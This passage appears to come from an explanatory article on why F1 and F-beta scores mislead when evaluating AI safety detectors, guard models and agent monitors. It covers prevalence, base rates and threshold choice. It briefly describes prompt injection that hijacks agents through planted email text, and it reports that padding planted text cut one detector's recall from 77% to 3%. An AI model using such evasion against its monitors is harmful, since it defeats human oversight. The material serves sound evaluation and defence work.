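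One proposed method chooses the β whose ranking is halfway between the precision ranking and the recall ranking, counted in swaps of neighbouring classifiers. This β was 0.426 for the medical challenge. For the 53 videos in a study of image-processing methods, it ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of them. The method is a reasonable way to balance two rankings when nobody has a view about which errors matter more, but a poor way to choose a safeguard, because the result depends on which classifiers are compared. Removing a few weak classifiers could change the chosen β, even though a missed threat would be as dangerous as before.

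*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, suggests F-beta for applications in which recall is β times as important as precision. Few people have an opinion about the relative importance of these two rates. They are more likely to have one about errors, for example that a miss is as bad as four false positives, and they then have to translate it into a β.

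F2 doesn't consistently match that opinion, even though its formula gives a miss four times the weight of a false positive. The exchange rate for F-beta is (1 + β²)/F − 1, where F is the F-beta score, so it varies with the score, as it does for F1. On F2, one more catch makes up for 4.8 false positives at Detector C's score, 5.2 at Detector A's and 6.2 at Detector B's. The rate approaches four only as the score approaches 1. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as four false positives would do better to add up the errors directly with that weighting.

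### The variable-weight objection

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, raised the objection that F1, when written as an ordinary weighted average, gives recall a different weight for different detectors. They were studying record linkage, the task of deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same person or thing. The weight on recall is:

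H / (H + number of flagged prompts)

The number of harmful prompts is the same for every detector, so the weight on recall depends only on how many prompts the detector flags. The weight is 0.462 for Detector A (350 flagged), 0.592 for Detector B (207 flagged), and 0.412 for Detector C (428 flagged).

Hand and Christen call this a major conceptual weakness. Christen and colleagues compare using F1 to measuring with an "elastic ruler". They say nobody would claim that recall matters twice as much as precision for a neural network but half as much for a random forest, another type of classifier.

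One could reply that nobody has to read F1 as a weighted average. It is one formula, applied in the same way to every detector, and the weights appear only when someone rewrites it. The weights always make the recall and precision terms equal, each being half of F1. For Detector B, the recall term is 0.592 × 0.650 and the precision term is 0.408 × 0.942, and both come to 0.385. Both terms are also 0.385 for Detectors A and C. It is therefore hard to read the weights as measures of importance.

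The exchange rate also supports the reply. For all three detectors, A, B and C, one more catch makes up for 1.6 more false positives. If F1 applied different standards to them, one would expect this rate to differ.

The alternative that Christen and colleagues recommend, a fixed weight of one half on each rate, makes the trade between errors vary more across these detectors. For a small increase in catches, each extra catch offsets about 0.8 extra false positives at Detector B, 2.0 at Detector A and 2.7 at Detector C. Operators and users experience errors in individual cases, so a stable trade between errors seems more useful than stable weights on rates.

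But the objection still holds. Detectors A, B and C have the same exchange rate only because they have the same F1. The rate falls from 3 for a detector that scores 0.5 to 1.22 for one that scores 0.9, however the formula is written. Hand and Christen are right that the trade-off in F1 depends on the detector when it should depend on the problem, but their weights aren't a good measure of how much it varies.

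They also explain how to use F1 fairly. If the evaluator sets each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of prompts, F1 weights precision and recall the same way for every detector. Precision and recall get equal weight when that number matches the number of harmful prompts, here 300. They advise against the common practice of plotting F1 against the threshold for several methods on one graph, because a score of 0.7 may mean something quite different for one method than for another. Plotting F1 against the number of cases flagged avoids this problem.

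This advice is sound, but following it makes F1 almost unnecessary. If 300 prompts are harmful and every detector flags 300, then precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of correct flags divided by 300, so the evaluator could simply count the harmful prompts each detector catches. Powers similarly observes that when the number of flags equals the number of actual positives, the choice between F1 and its main alternatives has little practical importance.

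### Averaging F-scores

Developers often test a detector on several datasets and report the average F1, as GLiGuard's developers did when comparing guard models. Powers argues that such averages are meaningless. Recall is the share of actual positives that the detector flags, so an evaluator can average it by weighting each dataset by its number of actual positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual positives, so it can be averaged by weighting each dataset by its number of flagged cases. F1 is the number of correctly flagged cases divided by the average of those two numbers, and that average doesn't count any real group of cases.

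Suppose we run two detectors on two test sets, each containing 300 harmful prompts. Detector D catches all 300 in the first set but only 60 in the second, with no false positives in either. Detector E catches 200 in each set, with 60 false positives in each.

| | Detector D | Detector E |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the first set | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| F1 on the second set | 0.333 | 0.714 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.667 | 0.714 |
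| F1 on the two sets combined | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| Average recall | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Recall on the two sets combined | 0.600 | 0.667 |

Detector E has the better average F1 across the two sets, but Detector D has the better F1 on the two sets combined. Average recall equals combined recall here because the sets contain equal numbers of harmful prompts. To make the average F1 match the combined F1, the evaluator would have to weight each set by its number of harmful prompts plus its number of flagged prompts. Detector D would need weights of 600 and 360. A detector with the opposite results, strong on the second set and weak on the first, would need 360 and 600, so no single set of weights works for every detector.

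Weighting by class size doesn't help either. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) examines an average of F1 scores across classes that weights each score by how common the class is. It finds that this average doesn't reliably rise with correct decisions and fall with errors, and questions why anyone would prefer it to accuracy.

Calling average F1 "meaningless" is probably too strong. Averaging weights each dataset equally, which is defensible if each one represents a different kind of harm, and it lowers Detector D's score for failing badly on one of them. A large gap in average F1 also likely reflects a real difference between detectors. But an average can hide a serious weakness even when the scores being averaged are identical. A guard model that performed like Detector C on fraud and like Detector B on self-harm would score 0.769 on both, and therefore 0.769 on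 average, while missing more than a third of the self-harm prompts.

### The reply that every single number loses information

Defenders of F1 can point out that any measure that reduces a detector's results to one number gives some different results the same value. Hand and colleagues say this about every performance measure, and Christen and colleagues concede it in their criticism of F1. For example, Detector A's accuracy is 85% with 50 misses and 100 false positives, and would also be 85% with 100 misses and 50 false positives.

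The reply is correct, so a tie between different detectors isn't in itself a fault. It is a problem if the tied detectors aren't about equally good for the person choosing between them. Detectors B and C are equally good for someone who would accept 136 more wrongly flagged prompts in return for catching 85 more harmful ones. Some operators might accept that trade, but B and C get the same F1 score whether or not an operator would.

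Different measures also make different assumptions, which can change the result. Hand and colleagues ranked four common types of classifier on two public datasets with ten measures, including F1 and accuracy, and found that a classifier's rank could change radically from one measure to another. The loss of information in every measure is therefore a reason to choose one carefully rather than use F1 by default.

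Hand and colleagues warn that using several measures can leave the evaluator without a ranking and can make comparisons circular, with one classifier beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first.

Christen and colleagues recommend never reporting F1 without precision and recall. Adding them takes a developer almost no extra work, and a reader who also knows how many harmful and harmless cases were in the test set can then calculate all four counts, apart from rounding. But the extra figures help only if someone reads them. Christen and colleagues consider F1 dangerous in automated tuning, where software tries many versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the highest score. A program that tunes a safeguard this way could replace Detector C with Detector B for a gain of 0.001 in F1, raising the miss rate from 6.7% to about 35% without anyone deciding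 to accept the increase.

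## How the share of harmful cases changes the F-score

Detectors A, B and C have the same F1 on a test set in which 30% of prompts are harmful. If that share were different, their scores would change and would no longer be equal, even if each detector treated every kind of prompt as before. Readers can't tell whether an F1 is good without knowing the share of harmful prompts in the test set.

### The score for flagging everything

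Consider a detector that flags every case without looking at it. It catches every harmful case, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the prevalence, because the cases it flags are simply all the cases. With q for prevalence, the harmonic mean of the two is:

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

This is the always-flag baseline, and it varies enormously:

| Prevalence | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 |
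| 1% | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.182 |
| 30% | 0.462 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.947 |

An F1 of 0.67 would be an excellent result on traffic in which one message in 1,000 is harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, flagging every message gives the same score, because recall is 1 and precision is 0.5.

Solving the formula for q gives F1/(2 − F1), which is F-star. This is the prevalence at which flagging every prompt would get the same F1. Detector A has an F1 of 0.769, so its F-star is 0.625. Its F1 is well above the baseline on its own test set, but flagging every prompt would match that score on a test set in which 62.5% of prompts were harmful.

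*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that flagging everything is also the best strategy by F1 for a detector that has learned nothing. Suppose such a detector flags c of the 1,000 prompts at random. On average, 0.3c of them are harmful, so its expected F1 is 0.6c/(300 + c). This rises with every extra flag, from 0.375 for 500 flags to 0.462 for 1,000. The same is true at any prevalence above zero. Lipton and colleagues point out that flagging everything is usually undesirable, since positive cases tend to be rare.

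Published test sets cover much of the range in the table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in, say, an email it reads. In the test sets that contained both harmful and normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied the share. Flagging every case would give an F1 of about 0.28 at the low end and 0.93 at the high end, so an F1 of 0.8 could be a strong result in one of these evaluations and worse than flagging everything in another.

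*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates detectors of agent failure on 165 runs of customer-service tasks. Of these runs, 144 are failures, a share that "no real deployment matches" by the paper's own account. One detector caught 63% of the failures with a false positive rate of 10%. Those rates imply a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of about 0.77, which is lower than the F1 of 0.93 that flagging every run would achieve.

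Comparing a score with the baseline can also show that a model barely distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize a plan that will end in an unethical act from its innocent-looking early steps. Half of the plans end in such an act. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is exactly the baseline and suggests that it called nearly every plan unethical. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.455. It missed 62% of the unethical plans but rarely flagged an ethical one, so its flags were evidence that a plan was unethical, which apparently wasn't true of the small model's flags.

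### The audit of R-Judge

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores on R-Judge, a well-known agent-safety benchmark, with the baseline of always answering "unsafe". In R-Judge, a model reads stored records of agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. The main metric is F1, with "unsafe" as the positive class. The current release has 571 records, of which 301, or 52.7%, are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" is right about those 301 and wrong about the other 270, so its F1 is 602/872, or 0.690.

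The researchers tested 22 models from nine developers and excluded one because too many of its answers were unusable. Answering "unsafe" every time would give an F1 of 0.690. Five of the remaining 21 models scored below that, with F1 scores from 0.30 to 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at recognising safe records and correctly cleared 97% of them, but its F1 was 0.702, only 0.012 higher than answering "unsafe" every time.

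Wang and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 at any prevalence. The table includes four of the models. The models' recall figures, and the F1 scores marked "about", follow from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

| | Specificity | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
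|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.59 | about 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost every record unsafe, and o3-mini labeled almost no safe record unsafe, yet their F1 scores are nearly the same. Their balanced accuracy scores are clearly different. GPT-4.1-nano has a higher balanced accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B but a much lower F1 score.

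However, o3-mini's low F1 partly reflects a real weakness, since the model missed about 45% of the unsafe records. Some models below the baseline also deserved their low scores. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 0.51, hardly better than guessing. The audit's narrower point is that an F1 of 0.70 on R-Judge can come from a cautious judge or from one that largely ignores the records, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

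The choice of metric also changed how strongly R-Judge results correlated with general knowledge. Across 20 models, their rank correlation with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.76 using F1 and 0.71 using balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 using specificity. Depending on the metric, a researcher could conclude from the same answers that more knowledgeable models judge safety better or that knowledge makes little difference.

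R-Judge was one of four benchmarks in the audit, which tested whether a developer choosing a model could use one safety benchmark in place of another. Three of the four had results for the same 18 models, and they ranked those models differently. An early comparison of seven models suggested that models that did better on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

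Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. The typical standard error of an R-Judge F1 was about 0.018, which is larger than o3-mini's lead over the baseline. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well score far above 0.690. The baseline is arithmetic, so it will stay at 0.690 as long as the records and labels stay the same.

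### Precision and F1 at any prevalence

An evaluator who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can calculate its precision and F1 for any prevalence. Write R for recall, f for the false positive rate and q for prevalence. Out of all cases, a share q is harmful, and the detector flags a fraction R of those. A share 1 − q is harmless, and the detector flags a fraction f of those. Precision is the harmful part of the flags divided by all the flags:

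Precision = Rq / (Rq + f(1 − q))

F1 is twice the true positives divided by the harmful cases plus the flagged cases:

F1 = 2Rq / (q + Rq + f(1 − q))

For Detector A, R is 0.833, f is 0.143 and q is 0.3. The second formula gives 0.5/(0.3 + 0.25 + 0.1), or 0.769, as before.

Both formulas assume that only the mix changes, not the kinds of cases.

Now suppose that Detectors B and C, which tied on the test set, each screen one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful:

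| | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 650 | 933 |
| Harmful messages missed | 350 | 67 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 17,100 | about 211,200 |
| Precision | 3.7% | 0.44% |
| F1 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

The detectors' F1 scores are no longer tied, and Detector B's is now nearly eight times Detector C's. On the test set, Detector C flagged 1.6 more harmless prompts than B for each extra harmful one it caught. Here it flags about 685 more for each extra harmful one. An operator might still prefer C, depending on how bad it is to miss a harmful prompt compared with flagging a harmless one.

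The same calculation at other prevalences shows how the ranking turns over:

| Prevalence | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.901 | 0.787 | 0.954 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 0.843 | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.667 |
| 30% | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.462 |
| 10% | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.487 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.388 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

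Detector C ranks first when more than 30% of cases are harmful and last when fewer are. A developer who adds harmless prompts to a test set can therefore reverse the ranking without changing any detector. When 90% of cases are harmful, Detectors A and B both score below the always-flag baseline, even though they clear most harmless prompts.

In *PreAct-Bench*, the ranking of two real models reverses when harmful cases become rarer. On the balanced test set, Gemma3-27B has an average F1 of 0.839 and GPT-5.4 has 0.815. *PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in studies of real chatbot traffic, though it acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. At that prevalence, Gemma's precision falls to 0.349, while GPT-5.4's is 1.000. Combined with their miss rates of 14% and 31%, these figures give an F1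 of about 0.50 for Gemma and 0.82 for GPT-5.4. Gemma scores higher on the balanced set because it misses fewer unethical plans, but it also wrongly flags more ethical ones, which lowers its F1 more when most plans are ethical.

Balanced accuracy avoids this instability because recall and specificity don't depend on prevalence, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how rare harmful messages are. Detector C's balanced accuracy is 0.861 and Detector B's is 0.816, so C ranks higher even in the traffic where more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate. Among those million messages, a point of recall is 10 harmful messages, while a point of false positive rate is 9,990 harmless ones.

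### Rare harm and the base-rate fallacy

A detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for actions such as sending passwords to an outside server. The best monitor prompted GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step. On 216 runs, half of them harmful, its recall was 95.4%, its false positive rate was 5.6% and its F1 was 0.95. A filter with 847 text patterns had an F1 of 0.65, slightly below the 0.667 that flagging every run would give.

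Felicia and colleagues then calculated the judge's precision for a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of harmful runs in their larger test collection. The result was 60%, so four flags in ten would be false alarms. They call this share realistic, but it comes from how they built the collection and not from counting harmful runs in use. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the same formula would give:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
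|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set) | 94.5% | 0.95 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.74 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

If 0.1% of runs were harmful, the judge would raise about 59 false alarms for every harmful run it caught. To get precision above 50% with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate below 0.1%, more than 50 times lower than the one it had.

Axelsson made the classic version of this argument in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and credited the idea behind it to earlier work by Matthews. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging what a test result means. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, like the fraud detector that Hand and colleagues imagined. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a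 1% chance of being sick.

He then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would leave signs of an attack in 20 of those records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the figure would still be 58%. But at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct even with perfect recall.

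Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks. He thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, but he based this on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security. When he compared published results with his requirement, he found that several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few others came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his prevalence was an assumption, but the worst detectors would still have failed with a somewhat different one.

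The F1 of newer detectors still depends on how common attacks are. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained to recognise hijacked agents caught 77% of attacks with a false positive rate of 19%. On their test set, where about half of the sessions were attacks, this gives an F1 of 0.79. At the same rates, if 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one, and F1 would be 0.14.

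### When the dependence on prevalence is useful

A good measure can change with prevalence. A flag from Detector C is less trustworthy when harm is rare, and anyone acting on its flags needs to know that. Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both settings, so a reader could easily see 93% and 21% and not realise that almost every flag would be wrong when harm is rare. Axelsson makes a related argument that false alarms should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of harmless events. F1 changes with prevalence as it should if the test set has the same mix of harmful and harmless cases as the traffic. The problem with many published scores is that the test set has a different mix, or that its prevalence isn't reported.

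Few test sets have the same share of harmful prompts as real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to label 300,000 prompts to build a representative test set with 300 harmful ones. Developers instead collect extra harmful prompts, measure the detector's recall and false positive rate and, if they are careful, use these to calculate what its precision would be in real traffic.

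That calculation magnifies small errors in the estimated false positive rate. Detector B wrongly flagged 12 of 700 harmless prompts, and one more would have added about 1,400 false positives to the estimate for a million messages. In *StepShield*, the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 108 harmless runs. A 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so its precision at a prevalence of 8.1% could be anywhere from about 42% to 77%. Even for a detector that flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, Abbasi and colleagues could only be confident that precision was at least 77% at a 2% attack rate. At one attack in 1,000, the same uncertainty means its precision could be as low as about 15%.

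The operator also needs to know the prevalence, but may not be able to estimate it from the detector's flags. Detector B would flag 1.78% of messages if one in 1,000 were harmful, and 1.71% if none were. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the detector's false positive rate, so the number of flags is almost useless for estimating prevalence.

Prevalence also depends on what counts as a case. Axelsson grouped log records into tens and warned that different attacks might call for different units. Similarly, an evaluator of a chatbot might count messages, conversations or users. Suppose someone sends 100 harmless messages to a service that uses Detector B, which has a 1.7% chance of flagging each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 82%. An operator who suspends accounts after a single flag should therefore not use a precision calculated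 per message.

Prevalence can change while a detector is in use. If an organised campaign raised the number of harmful messages from 1,000 to 10,000 in a million, Detector B's F1 would rise from 0.069 to 0.388. An operator tracking F1 each week might think the detector had improved, even though it would be missing ten times as many harmful messages.

### When the cases themselves change

A test set and real traffic come from different sources, so they often differ in the kinds of harmful and harmless cases they contain, as well as in prevalence. Recall and the false positive rate then differ too, and the formulas can't correct for this.

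Felicia and colleagues also ran the *StepShield* judge on a larger set of 1,278 runs, again half harmful, built from different incident templates. Its false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 36.4%, and its recall fell from 95.4% to 62%. At a prevalence of 8.1%, those changes would lower its precision from 60% to about 13%. The pattern filter's false positive rate fell from 77.8% to 18.6%, so it was lower than the judge's on the larger set. The researchers regard the smaller set as the fairer test, because they had used the templates behind the larger one to develop the filter's patterns. Even so, an operator can't know in advance which set their own traffic will resemble.

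A change in the mix of harmless cases can matter as much as a change in prevalence. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with a precision of 7.6% wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. Its overall false positive rate was 19% because hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test set. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

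Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect. The detector relied partly on which tools an agent used, such as an email client or a payment service. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools it had seen in training, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The false positive rate of a second detector, which read the sequence of tools, rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training the detectors with some tool names missing largely prevented this, but other changes still hurt performance. A third detector, which could interpret unfamiliar tool names, caught about 80% of attacks on the original test set but only 35% in banking tasks when it had been trained without any.

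Recall can also fall because the attacks are new. Axelsson noted that in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates dropped sharply on attacks the systems had not met before. False alarms did not increase correspondingly, but he suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks and not the harmless background traffic.

Attackers can deliberately lower a detector's recall. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, and their first detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks still fooled an agent. If so, a precision or F1 calculated from the original recall would be wrong at every prevalence.

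## Choosing a threshold by F-score or by the cost of errors

Detectors A, B and C each had a fixed threshold, but an operator usually has to choose one. A common method is to try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. Another is to assign a cost to each kind of error and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost. The two methods can give very different thresholds for the same detector.

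### The threshold that maximises F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that, if a detector's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. Calibrated means, for example, that 30% of the prompts with a score of 0.3 are harmful.

Suppose a system flags prompts one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be harmful. F1 is twice the number of harmful prompts caught, divided by the total number of harmful prompts plus the number of flagged prompts. Flagging one more prompt, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1. F1 is therefore highest when the system stops flagging at the first prompt whose probability of being harmful is below half of the current F1.

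Suppose that Detector A's scores are calibrated and that the 1,000 test prompts fall into five groups:

| Probability of harm | Prompts | Harmful prompts | F1 from flagging this group and all groups above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 | 200 | 0.727 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.769 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.747 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 0.632 |
| 0 | 350 | 0 | 0.462 |

Flagging the first two groups gives the highest F1, 0.769, with the same 250 true positives and 100 false positives as Detector A. Half of that F1 is 0.385, which lies between the 0.5 of the second group, which is flagged, and the 0.3 of the third, which is not.

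For F-beta, flagging one more item with probability p of being positive adds an expected (1 + β²)p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the best threshold is F/(1 + β²), where F is the highest F-beta the detector can reach. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues derive this threshold in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* as one case of a result that covers many other measures.

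The threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. Its exact value depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If no other case in the batch has a higher probability, maximising F1 means flagging it. If the batch is large and every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about two thirds and the threshold is about one third, so the same case isn't flagged. A safeguard tuned this way could block or allow a user's prompt depending on what other people had sent.

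### Tuning a detector that has learned nothing

The threshold rule also explains why a detector that has learned nothing gets its best F1 by flagging everything. It assigns every prompt the same probability, the prevalence q. The threshold is half the always-flag baseline's F1, or q/(1 + q), which is always less than q, so the detector flags every prompt.

Lipton and colleagues saw this behaviour in a real task. They trained a model to tag biomedical articles from the Medline database with any of 26,853 subject terms, using only titles and abstracts. They set a threshold for each term to maximise the average of the terms' F1 scores. The model tagged more than a third of the test articles with "Platypus", for which the threshold was 0.00023, compared with 0.458 for "Humans". The researchers suspect that compressing the text data had removed the rare words that identify rare topics, leaving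 the model with no useful information for some terms.

The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005. Nobody would use a detector with that score on its own, but one low score barely affects an average over 26,853 terms. When the researchers instead pooled the counts for all terms and maximised a single F1, they saw no such problem. A guard model with a separate threshold for each category of harm could fail in the same way. If it couldn't recognise one rare category, tuning for average F1 could make it flag every message under that category.

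Tuning on a limited sample can also produce the opposite error. Suppose a detector assigns scores at random and the highest-scoring case happens to be harmful. Flagging only that case can then give a higher F1 than flagging everything. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this can happen in samples of up to about a million cases. Lipton and colleagues simulated tuning on a million cases at a time. As they made positive cases rarer, the chosen threshold shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, although flagging everything was always the true optimum.

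### The expected-cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the second method. Let c_FP be how much worse it is to flag a harmless prompt than to pass it, and c_FN how much worse it is to pass a harmful prompt than to flag it. For a prompt with probability p of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

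p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 if the errors are equally bad, 0.1 if a miss is as bad as nine false positives, and about 0.001 if a miss is as bad as 1,000. At a low threshold most flags may be wrong, but Elkan points out that using one can still be rational. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

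Suppose Detector A's operator thinks a miss is as bad as four false positives. The threshold is then 0.2, so the detector flags the first three groups in the table, with 170 false positives and 20 misses. Together, these errors are as bad as 170 + 4 × 20 = 250 false positives. The threshold that maximises F1 gives 100 false positives and 50 misses, which are as bad as 300 false positives, so the operator would do better with the 0.2 threshold despite its lower F1.

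The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $20 payment only if it is above 34%. An operator could likewise set a much lower threshold for prompts about biological weapons than for insults.

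The rule needs probabilities that are correct for real traffic, and a detector calibrated on a test set with a different prevalence won't provide them. Elkan gives a correction formula equivalent to multiplying the odds of harm by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. On the test set, where 30% of prompts are harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means only a 0.9% chance of harm. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false positives would set a threshold of about 2%, and so should let the prompt through.

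Some guard models don't produce usable probabilities. A guard model normally answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and developers can use the probability it assigns to that word as a score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that does this and lets each customer set the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports well-calibrated scores for a guard that outputs only a label, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But it also reports that for a guard that reasons before answering, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

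### The cost ratio that F1 implies

Maximising F1 gives a threshold of F/2, where F is the best F1 the detector can reach. Minimising cost gives c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). Setting the two equal shows which costs would justify the F1 threshold:

c_FN / c_FP = (2 − F) / F

| Best F1 | Threshold | False positives as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.769 | 0.385 | 1.6 |
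| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

These ratios match the exchange rates between detectors with equal F1, and they don't depend on calibration. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet show in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification* that the link between the best F1 and fixed error weights holds for any set of classifiers, including ones that don't output probabilities.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 gives misses less weight as the detector improves. A developer whose detector has a best F1 of 0.5 would flag a prompt with a 30% chance of being harmful. After improving the detector to a best F1 of 0.8 and resetting the threshold to maximize F1, the developer would pass a prompt with the same 30% chance, although missing a harmful prompt would do just as much harm as before.

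Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 gives misses much more weight than false positives only if the best achievable F1 is low. For a miss to count as much as 1,000 false positives, that F1 would have to be about 0.002.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F-beta treats a miss as equivalent to (1 + β²)/F − 1 false positives, where F is that highest score, so a larger β gives misses more weight. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false positive and the highest score is 0.8, β has to be about 28. At that β, the highest score can only be 0.8 if fewer than about one case in 200 is harmful, because otherwise flagging everything would score higher. On the test set of 1,000 prompts, flagging everything would score more than 0.99, and β would have to be almost 32. The evaluator therefore needs the highest score to choose β, even though that score depends on β.

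Few evaluators use a β other than 1. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, searched the medical database PubMed and found 13,531 records for "F1 score", 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score".

### Break-even costs for Detectors B and C

The choice between Detectors B and C also depends on costs. On the test set, Detector C wrongly flags 1.6 more harmless prompts for each extra harmful one it catches, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than 1.6 times as much as a false positive. This break-even ratio changes with the fraction of messages that are harmful, q. It equals 0.686 × (1 − q)/q, which is about 685 when one message in 1,000 is harmful.

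The operator could also flag everything, or flag nothing, which amounts to switching the detector off. The table shows the range of miss costs, measured in false positives, for which each option has the lowest total cost.

| Cheapest option | Test set (30% harmful) | Traffic (0.1% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 0.06 | below 26 |
| Detector B | 0.06 to 1.6 | 26 to 685 |
| Detector C | 1.6 to 28 | 685 to about 11,800 |
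| Flag everything | above 28 | above about 11,800 |

Detector A ties with B and C at the break-even cost and never has the lowest cost on its own. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false positives should flag everything on the test set but use Detector B in the traffic. Minimising cost on a test set with the wrong prevalence can therefore be as misleading as maximising F1.

### When nobody knows the costs

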